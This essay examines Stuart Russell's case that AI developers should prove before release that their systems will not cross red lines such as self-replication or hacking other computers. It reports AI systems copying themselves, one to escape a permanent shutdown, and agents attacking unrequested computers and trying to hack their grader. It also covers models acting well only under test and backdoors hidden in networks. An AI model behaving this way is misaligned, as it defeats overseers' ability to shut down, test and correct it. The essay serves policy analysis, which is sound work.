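# Stuart Russell's case for requiring proof of AI safety before release

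## What Russell has asked regulators to require since 2023

Stuart Russell is a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on artificial intelligence for more than 40 years and co-wrote one of the field's standard textbooks. In 2016, he founded a research centre at Berkeley that works on AI safety (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, 2026).

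Since 2023 Russell has pressed governments for a law that would require companies to show a regulator, before releasing an AI system, that it will not do certain things, such as copy itself or break into other computers. A defined act that an AI system must never perform, whatever its user asks, is called a behavioural red line. Russell places the burden of proof, meaning the duty to establish safety, on the developer. In July 2023 he wanted regulators to pull misbehaving systems off the market, and by December he was also asking for proof before release.

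### Language models and how companies train them

Most of Russell's examples concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model assigns a likelihood to each sequence of words, which is high for common phrases such as "happy birthday" and low for rare ones such as "happy under". It can write text by repeatedly choosing a probable next word. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell explained that the quality of the text depends heavily on how many preceding words the model takes into account. With one preceding word, the output hardly resembles English. With three, it is fairly grammatical but wanders. The ChatGPT of early 2023 used about 3,000 and could produce long arguments and sizeable computer programs.

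The likelihoods come from a neural network, which Russell describes as a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training makes quintillions of small adjustments to those numbers, each meant to improve the network's predictions on a vast body of text. Nobody writes rules for what the model will say. Engineers can look at every number, but Russell considers the internals "largely impossible to understand".

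Two further stages turn the predictor into a product. First, paid workers hold conversations in pairs, one playing the user and the other the machine, and the model learns from the transcripts to answer questions. The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which thousands of people rank possible answers for accuracy, politeness, avoidance of improper topics and so on. The system learns a measure of answer quality from the rankings, and further training steers the model towards answers that score well. Russell told the senators that without RLHF, ChatGPT would be prone to racist remarks and would help with the development of bioweapons. RLHF reduces the frequency of such answers, "although not to zero".

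Russell also told the senators that language models could not add long numbers correctly, deliberate at length before answering, or easily devise complex plans. Later models have made those remarks out of date. But his case for regulation depends only on the claim that developers cannot say in advance what their systems will refrain from doing, and that ignorance is more worrying when a system is more capable.

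### Rules before release and penalties after it

A government can control a dangerous product through ex ante requirements and ex post enforcement. Ex ante requirements are those a company must meet before it releases the product, such as obtaining a licence or certificate. Ex post enforcement is action that the authorities or injured parties take after a violation, such as a fine, a damages claim or a recall. Russell and eight other members of an expert council made the same distinction for AI in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They classed registration, licensing and certification as ex ante, and fines and liability as ex post.

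Russell usually cites aircraft and medicines as examples of controls that apply before a product is sold. *AI Governance Day*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), reproduces his remark that a manufacturer needs an airworthiness certificate before it can sell an aeroplane, and that a drug company must put a medicine through extensive clinical trials.

The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Under ex post enforcement, the company may sell it, and the authorities can act only once they have evidence of a violation. An ex ante requirement keeps the product off the market until the company produces evidence of safety. Many industries are subject to both. An aircraft maker, for example, needs a certificate and still faces lawsuits after a crash. Russell has never proposed giving up ex post enforcement for AI, though his summaries of his position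 can sound as if he has.

### The testimony of July 2023

Russell testified on 25 July 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, at a hearing on principles for regulating AI. Four days earlier, the major AI companies had announced voluntary commitments. Russell objected that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour but promised only to "give significant attention" to them. He made a similar complaint about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which advised people to avoid high-stakes uses of its systems. This advice put the burden on users, many of whom may have little interest in preventing risks to others.

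Russell drew his general principle from nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and told senators that it also applies to sandwiches. In all of these fields, the provider must demonstrate that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone can deploy or sell it. "If that's not possible, so be it," Russell wrote. He has repeated this ex ante requirement, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, in various forms ever since.

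Such a rule needs criteria, but Russell conceded that he had none to offer for the gravest dangers. He said that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Nobody understood the technology well enough to prescribe a safe design either, as regulators can with standard nuclear plants. RLHF and similar methods could not solve this problem. Continuing the nuclear comparison, he said that they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

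For the meantime, Russell proposed a set of basic safety requirements, which he called necessary but not sufficient for safety. His testimony introduced them as conditions that all systems must satisfy "in order to be deployed", which sounds like a test before release. But the remedy he attached applied after release. He said a system that "exhibits unacceptable behavior" should leave the market immediately, possibly with a fine for the provider. His examples were self-replication, infiltration of other computer systems and defamation of real people, and he suggested a further rule against divulging secrets from the training data. In another passage, he wrote that systems that give guidance on biological and chemical weapons could not be allowed "to remain in the market", which implies that they have already been released. Under these specific proposals, without the general principle, a developer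 could release a model with no evidence about self-replication and would have to withdraw it only once it had replicated.

Around the safety requirements Russell set a good deal of administrative machinery:

- He asked for licences for AI providers, and for registration of software systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. This need not be onerous, he argued: an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open, and some 50,000 new ones open every year.
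- A new federal agency would bring expertise into government and write rules faster than Congress can pass bills. The European Union had just had to add an entire section on language models to its draft AI Act, because nobody had them in view when the drafting began.
- Providers would have to build in a demonstrably effective means of terminating a system along with all its copies, and to use it on detecting conditions such as self-replication. Russell took this duty from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had drawn up in 2018.

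The termination duty requires the developer to have a working termination mechanism before release. The licence is weaker than it may appear, because Russell proposed it for providers. It would permit a company to operate in the field without establishing that any given model is safe.

Russell's other requests included a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. Proof of safety came up mainly at the end of the testimony, as a future possibility. He predicted that developers would eventually build AI that was provably safe and beneficial, and that governments could then require it. He also described computers that would refuse to run any program that did not carry its own proof of safety. Until then, he wrote, the world would have to rely on regulation and a culture of safety.

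### From recall to prior proof

The term "red lines" does not occur in the July testimony, but Russell was using the idea in public by September. Fortune (2023) reported that his proposed regulations would amount to a series of red lines laid down by governments across the globe. He changed the order of his priorities in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he sent to a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. He referred the senators to the July testimony for the longer list of measures and said he would concentrate on "one basic principle", that the onus is on the developer to "demonstrate rigorously" to a regulator, before release, that a system is safe. This requirement ends the December executive summary, replacing the July summary's closing list of requirements whose violation should lead to removal from the market.

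Russell granted that "safe" was still too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement. But he argued that a regulator could, without first defining safety, "at minimum require proofs" that a system will not exhibit certain obviously unacceptable behaviours. These were self-replication, infiltration of other computers, defamation, and the disclosure of classified information relevant to national security. The list was nearly the same as the one he had given in July as grounds for a recall, but developers would now also have to satisfy the regulator on these points in advance.

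Russell kept the recall requirement. A system that crossed a red line should still face immediate termination and removal from the market, possibly with fines for its provider. Anyone can copy and run an open-source model, so he wanted the recall to reach every copy. Each would have to register itself and contain code through which a regulator could shut it down. Russell probably kept the recall alongside the proof requirement because he expected some proofs to fail, whether through weak evidence or through assumptions that did not hold in practice.

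Russell did not explain in December what he would accept as proof, and his later wording varies. The World Economic Forum article treats formal proof, a mathematical derivation that a machine can check, as the gold standard for software, but also allows other approaches, including a structured argument backed by evidence. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he asked for "formal mathematical guarantees". These are very different standards for a developer, but he has been consistent about who has to meet them.

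Russell wrote "Make AI safe or make safe AI?" after the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The paper contrasts building a system first and then trying to reduce its unacceptable behaviour "after-the-fact" with designing it from the start so that the behaviour cannot occur. RLHF is the obvious example of the first approach. Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), a news report on a later campaign, quotes this contrast. In his talk, Russell called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. "Make AI safe or make safe AI?" argues that developers should be able to say "with high confidence" that their systems will not exhibit harmful behaviours. Russell also expected red lines to improve developers' safety engineering considerably as a side effect.

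Russell wrote in the paper that no large language model could demonstrate compliance even with a short list of red lines. He did not regard this as an objection, since nobody excuses a medicine or a nuclear plant from its safety rules because compliance is hard. His proposal would make compliance a legal requirement, so it does not depend on AI companies voluntarily shutting down their models until they could prove them harmless. The report in Creative Collaboration scoffs at the notion that they would do so, and that seems right.

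### The campaign for an international agreement

On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York, the Global Call for AI Red Lines announced its launch in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The public campaign urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, and to enforce them. Seventy organisations and more than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and a co-founder of OpenAI. Russell also signed, and his centre at Berkeley was one of three co-organisers.

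The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader than Russell's own demand but vaguer on the point he cares most about, proof before release. It covers prohibited uses of AI by people as well as prohibited behaviour by AI systems, but it endorses no specific red lines. Its headline demand does not mention proof before release, though the supporting material does. The Call's website suggests that national regulators could license advanced systems, carry out mandatory safety audits and impose severe penalties, with an international body to verify compliance. A companion post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, comes closer to Russell's position, saying that red lines "should require proof in advance" that systems will not cross them.

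At a press briefing for the launch, Russell addressed the worry that developers might have no way to comply. He said they could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", as The Verge reported in *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. Russell's answer repeats his "so be it" of July 2023 and applies it to the central ambition of the leading companies.

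The campaign's timetable was more modest than its headline suggested. By the end of 2026, it hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or else a joint statement by willing governments launching them. A binding treaty, and any national licensing laws that followed from it, would come later. In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty.

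In a webinar in January 2026, Russell continued to argue for behavioural red lines with approval before deployment, and for legal liability, according to Stellar Moments, a third-party summary of the event. His argument for liability was that a company that can be sued needs insurance, and insurers require safety procedures before they will provide it. The following month, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he criticised governments more than companies. He told the news agency AFP, in remarks that Bove reports, that the heads of the main AI firms would like to disarm but that none of them can do it alone. He said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

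## Which behaviours would count as red lines

A developer can prove only a definite statement about a system, and "this system is safe" is not definite until somebody decides which outcomes count as unsafe. Russell said in January 2026 that this decision is fairly simple for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. A general-purpose AI system has countless uses and can do harm in countless ways, and he doubts that anyone could write them all into a rule. "Harm" is no easier to define than "safe", since people disagree about what harms them, and the damage often depends on what someone later does with an answer.

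Russell therefore asks regulators to name particular acts. His examples that month were replicating without human permission, posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. He thought common sense would rule out all three. Somebody still has to define each act, and some are much easier to define than others.

### Rules for people and rules for machines

A use red line bans people from using AI for a particular purpose, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens by their conduct. A behavioural red line bans an act by the AI system itself. The World Economic Forum article that Russell co-wrote gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, with access to webcams. The agent must not spy on people through them, even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request. A rule for users would not prevent this spying, because the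 user has asked for nothing wrong and may never learn of it.

According to the Forum paper, governments would enforce red lines on the use of AI mostly through penalties after a violation, as they do with other human conduct, while for red lines on AI behaviour they could also set requirements before release. This difference makes sense because software that computes a social score may do much the same arithmetic as software that computes a credit score, and its maker cannot prove what a future customer will do with it. An agent's maker has far more control over whether the agent switches on a webcam.

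Some subjects call for rules on both how people use AI and how the system itself behaves. The OECD post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists two rules on impersonation: people must not direct an AI system to mimic someone, and the system must never claim to be human. The second rule is harder for developers to meet because it must hold even when users try to break it, and users regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training. The post concludes that developers must ensure good behaviour for essentially all human inputs, so a low average error rate would not be enough.

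Many published lists of red lines also ban certain abilities. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in seven areas, from children's safety to autonomous weapons. One proposal would have barred the release of any system with "superhuman persuasion". A system might have that ability and never use it to manipulate anyone. Russell's red lines concern what a system will do, and a system also crosses them if it performs a forbidden act whenever a user asks.

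### What makes a good red line

The Forum authors listed nine candidates without recommending that governments adopt all of them: self-replication, breaking into computers, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physically attacking people, impersonating a human, defaming real people, unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information and discrimination. They said a good red line should be defined clearly enough for someone to measure violations, and should apply in all contexts, countries and periods. Violations should be severe, and so obviously unacceptable by society's norms that an ordinary person would not need an expert to explain what was wrong.

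They added that compliance should take more than an output filter, a program that checks a model's answers and blocks forbidden text. They wanted red lines to advance safety engineering, and a red line that developers could satisfy with a filter would not do that, even if the filter stopped the dangerous behaviour and protected the public just as well.

A clear definition matters most to Russell's proposal, because without one there is nothing to prove. With one, engineers can check whether a given action breaks the rule and look for a proof that the system never takes such an action, or for a counterexample. A monitor can also watch for breaches after release. The OECD post contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which might or might not include answering a prompt persuasively or acquiring more computing power for a harmless task. The post tentatively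 defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That definition would also cover an agent that installs a useful program at its user's request.

Under the post's remedy, policymakers, regulators and experts would mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then work through cases until little ambiguity remains between the two. The burden of proof would pass to the developer only after they had done this.

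Precise wording would also make it harder to weaken a red line without anyone noticing, though it could not prevent the change itself. David Manheim, a policy researcher, compares unenforced red lines to a "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign in a reservoir, which the managers move down whenever the water falls.

### Defining self-replication

Russell called self-replication "relatively easy to define and check for algorithmically, at least for simple attempts". Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, quote this remark and offer a definition of their own. A system replicates if it autonomously creates a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functionality, on a device to which it has access. The Forum article has a simpler rule, that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves.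 Neither wording sorts ordinary cases very well:

| What the agent does | Should a red line forbid it? | World Economic Forum wording | Pan and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up its own files, as its operator has authorised | No | Forbids it, read literally | Allows it, because the copy is not running |
| Starts a second copy of itself on its operator's machines to share the work | No | Forbids it | Forbids it if the copy can outlive the original |
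| Sends its files to an outside server and leaves them there | Yes | Forbids it | Allows it, because the copy is not running |
| Persuades a person to make the copy | Yes | Allows it, if "autonomously" means without human help | Allows it, because a human took part |

Participants at the London meeting raised the realistic worry that a capable model could get round restrictions by manipulating people into acting for it.

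An obvious fix is to forbid only copying that no human has approved, and a ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul used similar language. But a behavioural red line is supposed to hold whatever the user asks, and if an instruction counts as approval, this rule would let a system copy itself whenever a user told it to. Pan and colleagues instructed 32 AI systems, all built on models that anyone can download, to replicate themselves, and gave each ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once, and on that reading none of them broke the rule.

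In another test, the researchers told one system to keep itself and its processes running through an upgrade. The system read that the upgrade would shut it down permanently, then copied itself to another machine. The instruction had not mentioned copying, and whether it amounted to permission is debatable.

A better definition would start from the reason for the ban, which is that a copy may escape shutdown. It might read: an AI system must not copy itself, or try to, onto a computer where its operator cannot shut the copy down, whether directly or through people or other programs, unless the operator has knowingly approved that copy. This permits the backup and the second agent, but forbids the transfer to an outside server and the copy made by a contractor the system persuaded. It includes attempts because Russell wants to forbid those too, as signs of unacceptable intent.

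The definition still has two gaps. First, it doesn't cover a slightly altered copy or a newly built system that is just as capable. A joint statement by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but then someone must decide how close those abilities must be. Second, anyone who downloads a model becomes its operator and can approve as many copies as they like, so a regulator would have to decide whose approval counts. Neither gap looks impossible to close, and self-replication seems a fairly good red line.

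A red line against self-replication would also take more than an output filter to enforce, because a filter that looked for one pattern of commands would miss others. The systems that replicated used varying sequences of ordinary commands. About 90% of the time they transferred the whole folder at once, but sometimes they sent the files one by one or compressed them first.

### Weapons advice, defamation and impersonation

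Almost everyone agrees that an AI system should not help a terrorist build a biological weapon, but it is hard to say what counts as help. Russell told the Senate in July 2023 about an experiment with students at MIT, in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Taken together, this is plainly unacceptable, but a textbook might contain some of the same explanations, and a biosecurity official might need the list of suppliers. The Forum piece acknowledges that weapons advice is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and background knowledge. The OECD post would forbid "detailed, actionable assistance" to unauthorised users, so the system would have to know who is asking.

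Defamation is harder still. Russell's examples were false claims by ChatGPT that an American law professor had been found guilty of sexual harassment, that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes, and that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. Each claim would have been acceptable if true, so an engineer checking for violations needs the facts about the person as well as the system's output. A model that never said anything damaging about a real person would avoid the problem, but it could not report a genuine conviction. The line also fails on universality because, as the Forum authors acknowledge, defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries. They say much the same of discrimination, since the groups the law protects also vary.

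Impersonating a human falls in between. A rule that a system must never deny being a machine when someone sincerely asks is reasonably clear, apart from the word "sincerely", which allows for fiction and role play. The Forum wording goes further and requires AI systems to disclose that they are not human. This is harder to apply when a model drafts an email that a person sends under their own name. In a simple chat service, the company could comply by putting a fixed label on every message. The label would be useful to the public, but engineers would learn nothing from it about controlling the model.

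### Whether provable lines leave out most of the harm

Self-replication is the easiest of these four to define, but most of the harm that people fear from AI does not involve it. This suggests a general objection to Russell's approach, which is that red lines precise enough for proof will miss most harm, while broader ones will be too vague to prove. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, made the first half of this objection. The commenter thought Russell had one or two plausible candidates that were worth having but would probably cover only a small part of the total risk. Another commenter complained that the signatories had written no lines down, and took this as a sign that the task was impossible. That complaint is fair to the Call, but Russell has been naming red lines since 2023.

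A short list of red lines leaves out harms such as manipulation. Russell warned the Senate that chatbots used daily by hundreds of millions of people might gradually make the public more hostile to China and a nuclear war more likely. None of the nine candidates in the Forum article covers this. Participants at the London meeting tried to draft a red line on manipulation but disagreed about how much influence is "material". The Future Society reports that the effects differ from person to person and often come late, which makes causation hard to prove. Several participants feared that if companies insisted on quantifiable evidence first, nobody would ever address the harm.

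The same difficulty affects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make AI systems more capable. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit it. But developers already use AI to train and improve other AI, and the London participants noted that the process is continuous, so any threshold will look arbitrary.

In *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, Lee (2026) raises a different objection to red lines. Lee argues that rules about specific outputs have no natural end, because every dangerous output, phrasing and context needs its own rule, and that people usually write these rules only after the harm has appeared. This is a good argument against a rule such as "do not give instructions for making this drug", but a weaker one against a ban on self-replication, which covers every method of copying.

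Lee would base red lines on a model's priorities instead. Seven models answered about 397,000 questions that made them choose between two options, such as two values or two sources of information. One warning sign was choosing security over other values at least 95% of the time, and GPT-5-nano did so 96.6% of the time. Lee set the thresholds from the same seven models. These priorities are easy to measure, but nobody has yet shown that they are dangerous, and Lee concedes that their link to what a model does in free-form use still needs validation.

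Russell has two replies to the objection. One is that he only called the lines necessary for safety, not sufficient. This answers the claim that a partial rule is worthless, and it is stronger than it sounds. Self-replication and breaking into other computers are ways for a system to escape termination, and as long as people can shut a system down, they have a chance to correct its other faults. Prohibiting these two behaviours therefore helps preserve people's chance to correct many harms that no line describes. It does not help with harm that is complete before anyone notices, such as the harm from giving a bioterrorist useful advice.

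The reply is also hard to reconcile with a standard that Russell set in January 2026. He said that rules are effective only if compliance necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction the acceptable level is presumably zero. By his own account, compliance with a short list of red lines cannot guarantee that. A regulator could defend the list as a minimum, but should not let a company present its certificate as evidence that a system is safe in general.

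Russell also replies that he expects safety engineering to improve as a side effect. Whether it does depends on how developers choose to comply. If a company had to understand its model to show that the model would never try to copy itself, the company would learn something useful about the model's other behaviour. But it might instead run the model on locked-down machines where the model has no access to its own files. This could be a good way to prevent self-replication, but it would not improve the company's understanding of the model.

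## Why Russell wants proof before release

Once a regulator has a clear definition of self-replication, it must still choose between ex ante requirements and ex post enforcement. In testimony and articles over several years, Russell has given his reasons for wanting proof before release. Together they form an argument with five premises:

1. Some violations are too grave to allow even once.
2. Penalties and recalls cannot undo them.
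3. Safety training such as RLHF makes violations rarer, but gives nobody grounds for high confidence that they will not happen.
4. Testing does not supply the missing confidence.
5. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine already put the burden of proof on the provider.

Russell concludes that a system should stay off the market if its developer cannot show that it complies.

### Harms too grave to allow even once

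The worst harm Russell has in mind is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop or correct them. In a September 2026 Guardian article, he set the highest risk he would tolerate at about one in 100 million a year, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary whose title means "Certify, don't slow down". In an earlier interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he derived this limit from a nuclear standard of one meltdown in ten million years. Losing control of AI would be far worse than a meltdown, so a limit ten times stricter does not seem excessive.

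If loss of control killed all eight billion people alive, a risk of one in 100 million a year would mean 80 expected deaths a year. Russell says some heads of AI companies put the risk at one in ten or one in five, which would mean at least 800 million expected deaths over whatever period they had in mind.

Paul Christiano, who helped create RLHF and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, has estimated the risk for a single year. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in a November lecture he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI systems with unintended goals would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. When he joined the board, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). His 20% is 20 million times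 Russell's ceiling, though it also covers lesser disasters. All these figures are guesses, because nobody can measure the frequency of something that has never happened. But even if they were a million times too high, the risk would still exceed the ceiling.

Some researchers reject the view of AI behind these estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species that is autonomous and potentially superintelligent. If they are right, AI accidents will resemble other industrial accidents, which are sometimes terrible but leave people able to respond.

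An incident in 2026 makes the autonomy harder to dismiss. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading their work. Amodei fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. But the incident also counts against the premise in its general form, because breaking into computers is one of Russell's red lines, and by Amodei's account nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

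"Not even once" therefore fits loss of control and mass-casualty weapons much better than it fits the whole list of red lines. It doesn't fit defamation, which courts have dealt with after the fact for centuries. Russell seems to accept this, since he said in January 2026 that different harms warrant different tolerances for risk. A regulator could demand very strong evidence on a few red lines and accept weaker evidence on the others.

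### What penalties and recalls can do

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when lawsuits control risk better than safety rules in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). Lawsuits deter poorly when the harm exceeds what the injurer can pay, or when the injurer is likely to avoid being sued. They work better than rules when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after an accident.

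Liability gives a company less reason to prevent damage that it couldn't pay for. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could remove that risk for $1 billion. The precaution would prevent an expected $10 billion of damage. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so the precaution would save it only $100 million in expected damages, a tenth of the cost. Russell's argument for liability relies on insurance, but insurance helps only up to the amount insurers can pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

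A recall can at least stop further harm if the authorities can reach every copy, but they probably can't with open-source models. In his December 2023 statement, Russell called it "trivially easy" to remove the safety training from such models. Someone who can do that could presumably also remove the shutdown code he wanted in every copy.

Shavell's point about knowledge is a bigger problem for Russell, because AI companies do know more than governments. Amodei makes a related argument in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the most serious risks would take, so early legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required disclosure, and Amodei began to support binding rules only once he thought the risks were clear.

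Russell's rule avoids some of this difficulty because regulators only have to judge the developer's evidence. They don't have to know how to build a safe system, as they would if they prescribed the design. The companies' knowledge advantage is also smaller than usual, since they cannot fully predict their own systems either.

Shavell concluded that society often does best to use liability and regulation together. Russell and his co-authors take much the same view in their World Economic Forum article. They argue that the mix should depend on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent, and they warn that for high-stakes AI, ex post regulation alone "might not be sufficient". This position is milder and easier to defend than the one Russell takes on his own.

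### Why safety training is not enough

RLHF improves a model's behaviour on the kinds of conversation that its human raters see, but a model that behaves well on average in those conversations can still behave terribly in rare ones. Russell gave the Senate an example from his own research group's study of programs that play the board game Go. The programs were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent.

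Engineers could rule out such surprises if they understood how a model reaches its answers. In 2023 Russell said that hundreds of papers had tried to find out, without much success. His description of the internals as "largely impossible to understand" now looks too strong. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026) that in one open language model, roughly 90% of the neurons, the simple units that make up the network, have one main job.

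This is real progress, but it does not yet support a statement such as "this model will never copy itself". Copying would involve many neurons working together, and knowing what each one does separately does not show what they can do in combination. Meanwhile, models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

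People inside the companies share some of Russell's doubt. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

### What testing can establish

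Even if a developer tests a model many times without a failure, the results can only put a probable upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose the model breaks a rule with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* equals 3/*n* and smaller when *p* is larger. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure, for instance, is consistent with a failure rate of up to about three in a thousand.

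Russell's ceiling on the risk of losing control is one in 100 million a year, so each trial is a year of operation. To show by trials alone that the risk is below that ceiling, a developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a loss of control. A million copies running in parallel for a year would supply only one three-hundredth of that evidence. If the ceiling covers all copies together, each copy's risk has to be far below it.

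Trials are more informative about behaviour that can occur in a single conversation, since a company can run hundreds of millions of test conversations. But even if 300 million test conversations produced no weapons advice, the failure rate could still be one in 100 million. A service that handled a billion conversations a day might then give such advice ten times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in the tests as it will in use. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell disputed this assumption in "Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in Science in 2024. They argued that a sufficiently capable agent that learns from rewards to plan over long periods might collect more reward by stopping people from interfering with it. If the agent can tell that it is being tested, it has reason to behave well until the test is over, so passing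 is weak evidence that it is safe. A test realistic enough to fool the agent is dangerous, because it may give the agent a real opportunity to take control.

Models already consider very often that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse otherwise, and it might behave equally well in ordinary use if it were equally suspicious there. But a tester who cannot tell how much the suspicion affects behaviour cannot confidently apply the 3/*n* formula to real use, however large *n* is.

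Deliberate sabotage is another problem. Russell told the Senate about research showing that a company hired to train a network can hide an undetectable backdoor in it. An attacker can then use a specially prepared input to get whatever output they want. Ordinary trials would almost never include that input.

Testing is still useful because a single failure shows that a system breaks a rule, and tests without failures can rule out a high failure rate. To show that the rate is very low, engineers need some understanding of why the system behaves as it does, so that they can draw conclusions about cases they have not tested.

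### How far the comparison with other industries goes

Aviation already works this way. American and European authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would have to fly for about 340,000 years to show this by testing alone. Its engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of components they understand well. Reactor designers can likewise rely on well-established physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained network behaves.

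Medicines are a closer match, because doctors often prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands. Regulators approve them on evidence from clinical trials, without proof that they are safe. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 trial patients may still affect one in a thousand people, so some dangers are discovered only after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Society can accept this risk because a bad drug harms people one at a time and can't prevent its own withdrawal.

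Putting the burden of proof on the provider does not always work. The Boeing 737 MAX had been certified before two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. An AI regulator with less expertise than the companies would also be tempted to leave the assessment to them.

The comparison supports Russell on who should have to produce the evidence, but it does not show that the evidence must be a proof, or that AI developers can produce good enough evidence. In "When code isn't law" (2024), Russell, Brian Judge and Mark Nitzberg acknowledge much of the difference between AI and other technologies. They argue that deep learning systems get their behaviour from training, not intentional design, so nobody can directly analyse or audit them against a rule as earlier regulators did with those technologies. They would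 still keep the model of an expert agency with licensing powers, which could intervene quickly to contain the risks of today's opaque systems while governments supported research into designs that engineers can verify.

No major jurisdiction yet has a general AI equivalent of the airworthiness certificate. The EU AI Act requires a compliance assessment of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before they are sold, but it lets many providers do the assessment themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but developers can release these models without a regulator's approval. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments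 by the time they release a new frontier model. Amodei classes it as transparency legislation, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under SB 53, a developer could honestly report weak evidence of safety and still release the model.

### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

Russell concedes that no large language model could be shown to comply with his rule, so critics can fairly reply that it would ban the whole technology. A new aircraft is also illegal until it is certified, but its maker knows roughly how to get the certificate.

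Such a ban would do harm, because people who might have lived would die during the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

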